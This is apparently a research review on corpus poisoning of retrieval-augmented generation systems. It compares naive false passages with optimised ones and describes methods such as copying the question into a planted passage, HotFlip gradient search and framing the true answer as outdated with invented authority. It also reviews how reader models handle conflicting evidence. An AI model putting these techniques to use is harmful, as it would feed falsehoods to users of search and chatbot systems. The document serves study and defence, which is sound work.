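# Optimised contradictory documents in retrieval-augmented generation, and how they differ from naive poisoning

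## How false passages reach an answer, and what makes an attack naive or optimised

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents, called the corpus, for passages relevant to a question and gives the best few to a language model along with the question. Developers use RAG because a language model's training data doesn't cover last week's events or a company's internal files, and without that information the model may confidently make up an answer. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use RAG, as do chatbots that companies run over their own documents.

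The same dependence makes the corpus a target, since anyone who can add a passage to it can try to change an answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 papers whose main subject is an attack on such systems. In 42 of them, the attacker begins by planting material in the corpus. In a naive attack, the attacker states a wrong answer as fact and waits for the system to find it. In an optimised attack, the attacker also shapes the passage so that the search reliably returns it and the model prefers it to the correct passages retrieved with it. Optimised attacks succeed far more often, and researchers disagree about why.

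### From question to answer

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*?" The correct answer is Greg Wise.

Before anyone asks it, an embedding model has converted every passage in the corpus into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the system converts that too. A component called the retriever then compares the question's vector with each passage's vector, gives every passage a similarity score (usually a dot product or a cosine), and returns the *k* passages that score highest. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, lightly simplified, with $Q$ for the question, $D$ for the corpus and $T$ for a passage in it:

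$$E_k(Q; D) = \text{the } k \text{ passages } T \in D \text{ with the largest } \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that turn questions and passages into vectors; in some systems they are one and the same. The software pastes the *k* passages and the question into a single prompt. The language model that receives this prompt, the "reader" for short, then writes the answer $A$:

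$$A = \mathrm{LLM}\big(Q,\; E_k(Q; D)\big)$$

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) divide the same process into eight steps in *RAG Security and Privacy*. They point out that in the last step the reader draws on both the passages it is given and what it learned in training. If the training data included the film's cast list, a false passage about Willoughby also competes with what the reader learned from that list.

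The retriever selects very few of the passages in a corpus. A common test corpus, taken from Wikipedia for the question set Natural Questions, holds 2,681,468 passages, and most experiments set *k* at five or ten. Poisoning changes only $D$ in the two formulas. The attacker adds passages to the corpus, while the retriever and the reader still work as designed.

### Two hurdles

The formulas imply that a poisoned passage must meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. To meet the first, the passage must score high enough to enter the top *k*, because otherwise the reader never receives it. To meet the second, it must lead the reader to write the target answer, which is the wrong answer the attacker has chosen (for the Willoughby question, say, Hugh Grant).

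A passage can be retrieved and still fail to produce the attacker's answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the question, the retriever returned them every time, but the system gave the target answer to only 3% of the Natural Questions items. This low rate is unsurprising, since a copy of the question contains no answer.

Whether a poisoned passage is retrieved and whether it changes the answer also depend on different parts of the system. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran one attack against 432 configurations. For retrieval, they recorded whether a poisoned passage reached the top *k*, its rank, and how far its score was above or below that of the best clean passage (one already in the corpus). For generation, they recorded whether the reader abstained, answered correctly or gave the target answer. The retriever, the dataset and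 the size of *k* had the most influence on whether poisoned passages reached the reader. The choice of reader and the make-up of the databases had a major effect on the response.

How hard the generation condition is to meet depends on what else the retriever returns. If *k* is five and the retriever returns five planted passages about Willoughby, the reader sees only the attacker's text, and only its own memory might contradict it. If just one of the five is planted, the other four are clean and some of them probably name Greg Wise, so the reader has to choose between conflicting claims. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to earlier attacks mainly because, in their account, those attacks work only when false passages outnumber correct ones.

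Even without an attack, retrieval often returns few passages that support the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had a model check the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions items in an unpoisoned system, and for most questions fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. Even so, attacks seem to succeed much less often when false passages are not in the majority. The method of Zou and colleagues reached success rates of 88% to 97% on Natural Questions with five false passages per question. When Lu and colleagues limited it to one, they measured 30% to 46%. They also used different readers and a corpus of little more than a hundred clean passages, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the smaller number of false passages.

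### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual attacker in this literature can only add passages to the corpus. Lu and colleagues rule out deleting or editing existing documents, so the pages that credit Greg Wise remain in the corpus, and *ShieldRAG* (2026) rules out changing the user's question, the retriever or the reader. This kind of write access is realistic. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish web pages that a crawler will collect, or, as an employee, add files to a company's internal store. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

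The attacker also knows the question in advance and has chosen a target answer for it. This is a strong assumption, and Xu and colleagues class 31 of the 64 attack papers they cover as aiming at something broader than a fixed list of known questions. Many recent attacks also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is easy to obtain. Zhang and colleagues observe that the attacker can ask the system the question beforehand, and Lu and colleagues get a reference answer from a language model of their own.

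Attackers differ in how much they know about the system, and papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. For Zou and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic where a developer has adopted a publicly available retriever. Their black-box attacker has no access to those parameters and cannot query the retriever. Neither attacker has access to the corpus or the reader. For Arzanipour and colleagues, a black-box attacker may query the whole system and study its replies, and a white-box attacker may have the reader's parameters as well as the retriever's. Two "black-box" results can therefore involve attackers with quite different powers.

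Last comes the injection budget *N*, the number of passages the attacker may add for each question. It means little except in relation to *k*. With *N* = 5 and *k* = 5 the attacker can fill the prompt. With *N* = 1 and *k* = 10, the setting that Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, uses, the planted passage is at most a tenth of what an ordinary system retrieves. (Zhang and colleagues use the letter *N* for the number of passages retrieved, which invites confusion when one compares papers.)

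### Neighbouring attacks

In its older sense, poisoning a machine learning model means tampering with its training data so that it behaves badly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates control over training data from control over documents that a model takes in at run time in its taxonomy of attacks. Corpus poisoning needs only control over run-time documents. The background section of *TRIS* (2026) makes the same distinction. Corpus poisoning leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and removing a poisoned passage removes its influence on later retrievals.

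Poisoning is harder to distinguish from prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will process. An injected passage about Willoughby would contain an instruction to reply "Hugh Grant", whereas a poisoned one would contain the claim that Hugh Grant played the part, from which the model would infer the answer. Zou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both insist on this difference. NIST distinguishes the two less sharply, classifying tampering with run-time documents as indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues keep separate categories for false knowledge planted before retrieval and retrieved text that carries commands, though they place several mixed cases in the first category.

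Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few misses and few false alarms. But a detector that looks for commands would miss a false passage that contains none, such as an incorrect paragraph about film history.

### Naive poisoning and optimised contradiction

Naive poisoning means inserting a plausible false passage without optimising it to be retrieved or to outweigh the correct evidence. The passage can still be well written. In Korn's version, a language model wrote an incorrect answer and a supporting passage of 80 to 120 words in the style of the surrounding documents, and Korn added the passage to the corpus unchanged. In the systems with a standard top-ten search, the retriever returned such passages for about 61.5% of questions, only because a passage on the right subject tends to resemble the question. Korn treats these passages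 partly as a stand-in for the honest mistakes and outdated pages that any large corpus contains.

Zou and colleagues use the term "Naive Attack" for a bare copy of the question, which is not what this report means by naive poisoning. Their nearest equivalent is the "Disinformation Attack", though it is not wholly naive, because they tested its text on a language model before planting it.

An optimised contradiction is a poisoned passage the attacker has designed or revised so that the retriever returns it and the reader prefers it to the clean passages beside it. Optimisation here covers three different kinds of work, not all of it mathematical, and an attack may combine them.

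Only one of these is optimisation in the strict sense, meaning a search over the words, or fragments of words, in the passage. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can compute which substitutions would move the passage's vector closer to the question's, make them, and repeat. Zou and colleagues do this in their white-box attack with an existing method, HotFlip, which takes about 26 seconds per passage. The attack in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) alters single characters to raise the passage's score from a reranker, a further model that re-sorts the retriever's shortlist.

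Attackers use these searches mainly to get the passage selected. Using gradients to optimise the whole process, including the final answer, is much less practical. Zhang and colleagues explain that gradients cannot pass through the discrete steps of picking the top passages and picking the next word, and that the attacker would also need the reader's parameters and the clean corpus.

A much simpler way to get a false passage retrieved is to copy the question to the front of it, since no other text resembles the question as closely. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports that the rest of the passage may matter little to the search. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, adding the false content to the copied question changed a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.0014 or less for all three retrievers. On a second collection,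 NFCorpus, the change reached 0.045 for a retriever that scores by meaning, so the added text does sometimes affect ranking.

The second kind of work is repeated revision. The attacker drafts a passage, gives it to a test model with the question, and checks whether the model produces the target answer. If it does not, the attacker has the passage rewritten and tries again. Zou and colleagues allow up to 50 attempts but need fewer than three on average. Lu and colleagues allow two revisions, and found that the unrevised passages already achieved much of the effect. Both procedures are limited because the test model receives only the false passage. Passing the test shows that a model will repeat the claim when nothing contradicts it, which is easier to achieve than having the model repeat it when another page credits Greg Wise.

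The attacker can also shape the passage's argument by choosing how it addresses its disagreement with other sources. In the CorruptRAG attack of Zhang and colleagues, the passage presents the correct answer as outdated, and in ToxicRAG it describes how the accepted answer supposedly changed. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a passage of at most 100 words with four parts: a statement of the false answer, the names and details from the question, a denial of the correct answer with a specific reason, and an appeal to an authority. The aim is to settle the conflict before the reader compares any sources. These methods require neither gradients nor access to the system under attack.

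### The Willoughby question under both attacks

Hugh Grant is a well-chosen target answer because he played Edward Ferrars in *Sense and Sensibility*. Genuine passages about the film therefore mention him too, and a model with unreliable knowledge of the cast could easily accept him as the answer.

A naive passage would look like an ordinary paragraph about the film. It might cover the director and the source novel and name Grant as Willoughby in passing. The retriever would return it only if it happened to match the question closely enough. The reader would then find one source for Grant and perhaps two for Wise, with nothing to explain the difference.

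In the example that Lu and colleagues sketch, an optimised passage opens with wording close to the question's and then acknowledges that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise. It claims that newly catalogued studio contracts have exposed a labelling error and that several film archives now attribute the role to Grant. The clean passages that name Wise are still present, but the reader can now explain them as the earlier cast lists. If a first draft mentions Grant but still leaves Wise as the answer, the revision step sharpens the final sentence. Lu and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, not as evidence that it works, which would require counting how often such passages change the answer.

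### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attack succeeds. Papers define success differently. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears as a string of text in the system's answer, and *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) uses much the same rule for its main results. Under that rule, an attack succeeds even if the reply says that one source names Hugh Grant but Greg Wise played the part. Korn's rule excludes that reply because it requires the response to convey the target answer without giving the correct one. Lu and colleagues ask a language model to judge whether the answer adopts the target claim, and require that the system had not already adopted it before the attack.

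An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how answers are scored. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) scored the same 100 answers to HotpotQA questions in two ways, with one poisoned passage planted per question. The attack succeeded on 60 by string matching, but on 35, with another 9 uncertain, when a model judged whether the answer endorsed the target. Without any poison, 17 answers still contained the target string. Of the 60 answers counted as successes by string matching, 46 contained the target string only when the poison was present.

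Zou and colleagues compared string matching with their own judgement of the answers and found the two close. String matching gave 97% for both reader models, while their own judgement gave 98% for one and 92% for the other. But they had planted five passages for a prompt that held five. With hardly any correct evidence in the prompt, a model has little reason to mention the false answer and reject it, so string matching causes few problems. It becomes unreliable in more realistic attacks, where the prompt also contains correct evidence.

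A second choice concerns which questions go into the calculation. Korn ran the naive attack on a plain retrieve-then-answer system, with one planted passage, *k* = 10 and 921 questions from Natural Questions. The same run yields four different rates:

| Questions counted | ASR of the naive attack |
|---|---|
| All questions | 32.8% |
| Only those where the retriever returned the poisoned passage | 52.1% |
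| Only those the system answered correctly without poison | 30.7% |
| Only those that meet both conditions | 49.3% |

An operator who wants to know how often a careless falsehood would do damage needs the top figure. But that figure combines retrieval with the reader's response, so a low value could mean either that the reader did not adopt the false claim or that it never received the passage. Counting only the questions where the passage reached the reader isolates the reader's part, and the rate rises by nearly 20 points. The filter on prior correctness removes questions the system would have got wrong anyway, which matters most when comparing systems of unequal accuracy.

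Measuring persuasiveness only on questions where the false passage was retrieved can bias a comparison between naive and optimised attacks. A naive passage is retrieved for questions whose wording an ordinary paragraph happens to match, whereas an optimised passage that begins with the question is retrieved almost always. A fair comparison of persuasiveness therefore requires the same questions under both attacks.

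### Three accounts of why optimised passages work

On one account, an attack succeeds mainly because the attacker can reliably get many false passages into the prompt, and the reader model gives the answer that most passages support. If enough false paragraphs name Hugh Grant, the model will answer with his name even though other paragraphs name Greg Wise.

Another explanation is that optimised passages gain their advantage by discrediting the truth. A single passage is enough if it gives the reader a reason to disregard the others, as the story of the corrected studio records does.

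The remaining account concerns how well the false passage fits with the clean ones. The attacker first gathers facts and passages as an estimate of what the retriever will return, then writes a false passage that agrees with them wherever possible. It would correctly name Ang Lee as director and Kate Winslet as Marianne, follow Austen's plot, and change only the name of the actor who played Willoughby.

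## How language models read passages that disagree

All three accounts depend on how the reader model behaves when its passages disagree, which researchers have also studied without an attacker. They write or collect conflicting passages, put them in the prompt, and count how often the model gives each answer. They do not tune the passages against a test model, so the results show how often an ordinary false passage determines the answer and which tendencies of the model an attacker could exploit.

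### A passage against memory

A false passage naming Hugh Grant may contradict only the model's memory, or it may also contradict another passage that credits Greg Wise. Results from the first case do not carry over to the second. Knowing that a model answers from the prompt rather than from memory doesn't help to predict its answer when the prompt supports both actors. In the second case, the model's memory also agrees with one of the passages, which may influence which one it chooses. The order of the passages and the number supporting each actor can only matter when there are several passages.

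Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, measured both situations. They asked eight models questions without any documents and recorded each answer, along with the background the model gave in support of it. They then picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage arguing for that one. They dropped items where a passage did not clearly support its answer, or where the model changed its answer on seeing its own background text. In the test itself the model chose between the remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain". The main measure, the memorisation ratio, leaves out the uncertain replies:

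$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here $f_m$ is how often the model gave the remembered answer and $f_c$ how often it gave the contrary one. The ratio is not a measure of accuracy, since the remembered answer may be wrong. These are the ratios on PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works:

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against the remembered answer | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
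| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

The result in the top row overturned an earlier finding that models mostly ignore contrary passages. Earlier researchers had made such passages by swapping one name for another, which produced incoherent text, such as a passage placing the Washington Monument in London, capital of the USA. When Xie and colleagues used coherent passages instead, the models nearly always followed them.

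The other rows show the effect of a single supporting passage. GPT-4 gave its remembered answer 9% of the time when nothing in the prompt supported it, and half the time when one passage did, even when two others contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects, while ChatGPT chose its remembered answer less than half the time when each side had one passage.

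Newer models still follow a lone contrary passage more often than not. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on the dataset of Xie and colleagues and on a harder set of questions from psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly without documents. The models followed the contrary passage in most of their answers on both sets. They followed it least often on FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to the correct answer more often than the other three.

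How much a model's memory competes with the retrieved passages also depends on the system's instructions. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) instructed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer only from the passages supplied and otherwise to reply that it lacked information. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly, compared with 77.6% when it was given clean retrieved passages.

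Fasolino then altered some of the three retrieved passages by rule, changing a name or a number or inserting a negation. The "fooled rate" is the share of previously correct answers that stopped being correct:

| Passages altered, of three | Fooled rate | Answers repeating the inserted falsehood | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
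| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Tampering prevented correct answers far more often than it produced false ones. Of the answers that repeated an inserted falsehood, 57.6% also declined to commit to it. A string-matching test like the one described earlier would count those as successful attacks.

These figures apply only loosely to corpus poisoning. In the experiment, a tampered passage replaces a true one, so each step down the table both removes correct evidence and adds false evidence, whereas a poisoner leaves the clean passages in place. The experiment also used only 37 distinct questions, and the rows probably contain different mixtures of them, because a rule can alter only passages that contain the kind of detail it changes. With no passages altered, the model declined to answer in 31.3% of runs in the top row, compared with 12.2% in the separate test with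 clean passages. The figures replace those from an earlier version of the study, whose supposedly clean baseline contained an altered passage. Fasolino has withdrawn several claims based on that version, including a ranking of the three kinds of alteration.

### One passage against another

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examined which features of a passage lead a model to favour it over one that contradicts it. The researchers had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and used Google to collect web pages on both sides. They gave each model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and told it to use only that text. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supports. For Llama 2 Chat, one of five models tested, the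 data included 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor of a win was how closely a paragraph's vector matched the question's, which is also what a retriever measures. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a harmless one that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the style more objective or technical made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a line at the top that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate. Copying the question into a poisoned passage, which gets it retrieved, might therefore also make the model more likely to favour it.

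Relevance may not be the right name for this, because another successful edit added a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, which could help by making the text clearer rather than more relevant. All five models are also old now.

Most retrieved sets are more complicated than two contradictory paragraphs. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) tested a setup closer to a naive attack. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question, had a language model write a passage supporting a similar but wrong answer, and inserted it at a random position. They counted only questions the reader model had answered correctly before the insertion. On Natural Questions, the eight reader models kept between 58% and 83% of their correct answers and switched to the false one in 12% to 33% of cases. GPT-4o mini kept 75% and switched in 16%.

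Korn's naive passages did much better, with a 49.3% success rate on comparable questions, though Korn used different readers and retrieved ten passages. These results differ too much to provide a single naive baseline for judging an optimised attack, and a comparison has to use the same reader.

### When the evidence is already divided

Real searches return groups of documents, some of which repeat each other. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset built for this case, with 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. Each question has about nine documents, split almost evenly between the two sides. Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents and then checked whether adding documents reversed it.

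In the next test, on 200 questions, Naphade supplied only documents that opposed the model's initial answer, and increased their number. The documents were all different in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

| Reader | Answers flipped, all questions | Flipped by distinct opposing documents | Flipped by paraphrases of one opposing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
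| Gemini 2.5 | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents in every reader, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, the finding in psychology that people rate repeated statements as truer. But among the answers that flipped, it took more paraphrases to change the answer (1.7 to 2.2 on average) than distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5). For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents were more effective than paraphrases when the prompt held only one or two. The paraphrases' later advantage may be partly because distinct documents run out, since the questions have fewer than five per side on average, while a model can paraphrase one document indefinitely.

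None of these prompts contained a document defending the initial answer, so they resemble an attack whose documents fill the prompt. Naphade's balanced-context test is closer to an attack in which documents supporting the initial answer are also present. It begins with one document for each side and then adds more on one side. Flip rates fell substantially, and the models needed more evidence before they changed their answers. Naphade plots these results as curves and gives no summary rates. Each further paraphrase also had less effect than in the earlier prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents now had more effect than paraphrases, but in the smaller models paraphrases still had more effect in some cases.

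An attack that relies on repeating a claim is most effective when nothing else in the prompt disputes it. A single unpoisoned passage that contradicts the claim weakens the effect but does not eliminate it.

Naphade also concludes that larger models change their answers less, but the evidence is uneven. The reported average shift in Llama 3.1 70B's probability of answering "yes" is 0.0074, which is hard to reconcile with the model changing its answer on 12.1% of the questions. The figure is close to the difference between the model's average probability without the documents (0.681) and with them (0.688), in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. Naphade's fitted curve across ten Llama and Qwen models suggests a milder trend, with the shift shrinking by about a third between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

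### Which passage comes first

The order of the passages can affect a model's answer, but the size and direction of the effect vary between studies. Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, GPT-4 hardly responded to order, and Llama 2 7B strongly favoured the last passage. Llama 2 7B gave its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% of the time when the contrary passage came first. Naphade found a small advantage for the first position in balanced prompts, where Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting it came first.

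Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, report a much larger effect. They tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, on 5,781 sets of conflicting passages covering six kinds of conflict. In three of the six kinds, all the passages are legitimate and the task is to summarise them fairly. They estimated each passage's contribution to a summary by using a small scoring model to measure how much more probable the summary became when that passage was present. These estimates agreed with human ratings about as well as the human ratings agreed with each other.

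In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, the first passage contributed 69.0% when the passages described different people with the same name, although these sets average about three passages. Its share was 38.4% when the passages differed in level of detail and 35.0% when they took opposing views. The first passage still dominated when Yang and colleagues shuffled the order, with shares of 59.0%, 35.3% and 47.4%, so its advantage comes more from position than content. All seven models drew more on earlier passages.

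These shares describe summaries, where a model can draw on every passage but gives some too little space. They do not show that a model will accept a false passage placed first when a question has one correct answer. For such questions, Yang and colleagues report only accuracy. On sets that mix true evidence with misinformation, GPT-5 answered 61.5% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 27.5%. Current models may do better, but these scores are low enough that a false passage could often succeed without being optimised.

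### Whether the answer mentions the disagreement

A user who learns that the sources conflict can check them. In multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict, although every prompt contained one and required the model to justify its choice. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the justification they gave the user. Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks based on a false document. Nearly all responses flagged the document when it was among the least plausible, but only about a quarter did when it was among the most plausible.

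Models handle contradictory passages better when the prompt asks them to look for conflicts. Naphade found that they then detected the conflict more than 89.8% of the time and matched documents to the correct side more than 76.2% of the time. Their matching was least accurate when nearly all the documents were on one side, as in small-budget poisoning, where one false passage sits among several clean ones. Park and Lee had tested this arrangement on older models, also with an explicit request to look for conflicts, and the models caught between 0.35% and 36% of the conflicts on Natural Questions.

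Asking a model which document influenced its answer is less useful. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would most affect its answer, the model was right on 26% of 200 questions.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) examined longer answers in *ConflictScore*. Their method splits a response into single claims, and for each claim a language model labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim counts as contested if at least one source supports it and another contradicts it. On a benchmark of 2,293 claims with known labels, the method distinguished contested from uncontested claims with 93.5% accuracy.

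Liu and colleagues then had three models write 100 short reports each from conflicting web pages. About half of the claims in the reports were contested. Asking for caution barely helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the contested share was 51.3% with no guidance, 50.4% with a request to hedge and 50.2% with detailed rules. For Qwen3 32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be too strict, because it can count both claims as contested when a balanced report attributes one claim to one source and the opposite claim to another.

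### Dates and signs of authority

Several optimised attacks use documents that describe the correct answer as outdated or cite an official correction. These attacks rely on the model favouring newer or more authoritative text. Studies without an attacker have tested this preference less than one might expect. For example, Wan and colleagues and Naphade both removed publication dates and web addresses from their documents.

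Yang and colleagues used dated passages to test whether a model can reason with dates, not whether it prefers the latest source. One question asks which university a researcher attended in 2030, and the model has to work out which passage covers that year. GPT-5 answered 68.0% of such questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B 19.5%. A model could answer them all correctly without any general preference for the latest source. Park and Lee print one real case in which a model seems to prefer the newer passage. One passage gave the membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, as 15 in June 2018, another gave it as 14 in May 2017, and the model answered 15. But the newer passage was also listed first, so the answer could reflect its position rather than its date.

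Whether a passage's apparent authority sways a model seems to depend on how the passage signals it. In tests by Wan and colleagues, scientific references and an objective tone did not make passages more convincing. Luo and colleagues presented the same false claims as social media posts, encyclopedia entries and scientific articles. The main effect was on Claude Sonnet 5, which carried out the requested task less often as the document became more formal. Naming an authoritative source may work better than imitating its style. Luo and colleagues cite a medical study in which attributing a false claim to an official guideline, instead of to the person making it, changed how often the claim misled models.

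### How well the evidence supports each tendency

| Tendency of the reader | Support | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to context | Well supported | Holds in 2023 and 2026 models when a coherent passage faces only memory; weaker when the passage is absurd or another passage contradicts it |
| Order | Mixed | Most studies find an effect, but older models differ in direction, and the effect ranges from a few points in yes-or-no answers to dominance in summaries |
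| Repetition | Well supported for uncontested claims, mixed for contested ones | Paraphrases flipped more answers in all four of Naphade's readers, but had less effect once the prompt contained both sides |
| Relevance to the question | Mixed | Wan and colleagues raised win rates by editing passages, but only in older models, and some edits also made the text clearer |
| Apparent recency | Weak | Existing tests measure reasoning with dates, not a preference for newer text |
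| Apparent authority | Mixed | Scholarly style does not help and sometimes backfires; a named official source may help |

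## The view that retrieval and repetition do most of the work

A plain falsehood often misleads a reader model that receives it. The retriever failed to return Korn's naive passages for nearly two in five questions, but when it did return them, they produced the wrong answer about half the time. Repetition also helps, since Naphade's reader models changed more answers when they saw several paraphrases of one document and nothing that disagreed. On this view, optimisation mainly serves to get the falsehood into the prompt, preferably several times, and the wording matters little as long as it states the wrong answer clearly.

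PoisonedRAG, the attack that many later studies use as a baseline, provides the best evidence for this view.

### How PoisonedRAG builds a passage

Zou and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. For $M$ questions $Q_i$ with target answers $R_i$, the attacker looks for the set of planted passages $\Gamma$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\; E_k(Q_i;\, D\cup\Gamma)\big) = R_i\big]$$

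The bracket is 1 when the system gives the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate. An attacker who cannot see the corpus or the reader cannot maximise it directly, so Zou and colleagues try to satisfy the retrieval and generation conditions instead. They test the generation condition with the false passage alone, assuming that a passage that succeeds by itself will also do well alongside others.

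The two conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to the question is the question itself, which persuades nobody. The solution is to build the passage from two parts:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. The attacker first has a language model write the persuasion part, $I$, in about 30 words, and has it redrafted if it fails that test. The retrieval part, $S$, has to make the whole passage resemble the question without making $I$ less persuasive.

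In the black-box version $S$ is simply a copy of the question. In the white-box version the attacker searches for the text that brings the passage's vector closest to the question's:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'} \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

The HotFlip search starts from the question and uses the gradient of the similarity score to choose which token (a word or word fragment) to swap. The finished passage opens with a jumble of words from the question and unrelated fragments, followed by a fluent false paragraph. Zou and colleagues also tried TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms and so keeps the text readable. It took 64 seconds per passage, compared with 26 for HotFlip, and its success rate on Natural Questions was 93%, compared with HotFlip's 97%.

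Optimising the passage with gradients helped very little compared with copying the question into it. With PaLM 2 as the reader, both versions had a 97% attack success rate on Natural Questions, and the copied question did better on HotpotQA, at 99% against 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip slightly damages the meaning of the passage. They also suspect that a copied question makes the reader more likely to adopt the passage's answer, as well as making the passage more likely to be retrieved, and the results of Wan and colleagues also suggest this.

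Zou and colleagues adapted GCG, a gradient-based method for breaking a model's safety training, to search for text that would make a reader model give the target answer. It succeeded on only 1% to 2% of questions, because the retriever never returned the text.

### The evidence for reach and numbers

With five planted passages per question and PaLM 2 as the reader, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions items, 99% of HotpotQA items and 91% of items from MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches. Across all eight readers the range was 88% to 99%. Zou and colleagues then planted each part of the passage separately. The figures in brackets give the share of the five retrieved passages that the attacker had written:

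| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| False paragraph only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Question and false paragraph | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

The false paragraph alone accounts for most of the attack's success. On HotpotQA, where the retriever almost always returns the paragraph even without a copy of the question, adding one does not raise the success rate. On Natural Questions, adding the question doubles the attacker's share of the prompt and raises success by 28 points. On MS MARCO, it more than doubles that share and raises success by 34 points.

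Effort spent on the paragraph itself seemed to matter less. Attacks often succeeded even when the attacker made only one attempt at each paragraph, and small models such as Llama 2 7B wrote paragraphs that worked 92% of the time on Natural Questions.

One result in the same experiment doesn't fit this view. In the white-box version, the false paragraph alone filled 93% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions but succeeded only 51% of the time, less often than the black-box paragraph did with half as many places. Zou and colleagues do not explain this. Their method allows the gradient search to alter the paragraph as well. If it did, the damaged wording could explain the lower success rate, and wording would then matter even when nearly all the retrieved texts are poisoned.

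### How much of the prompt the attacker holds

The headline results depend heavily on the ratio of planted passages to retrieved ones. If the retriever returns every planted passage it has room for, the attacker's share of the prompt is $\min(N, k)/k$:

| Planted (*N*) | Retrieved (*k*) | Attacker's share | Clean passages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

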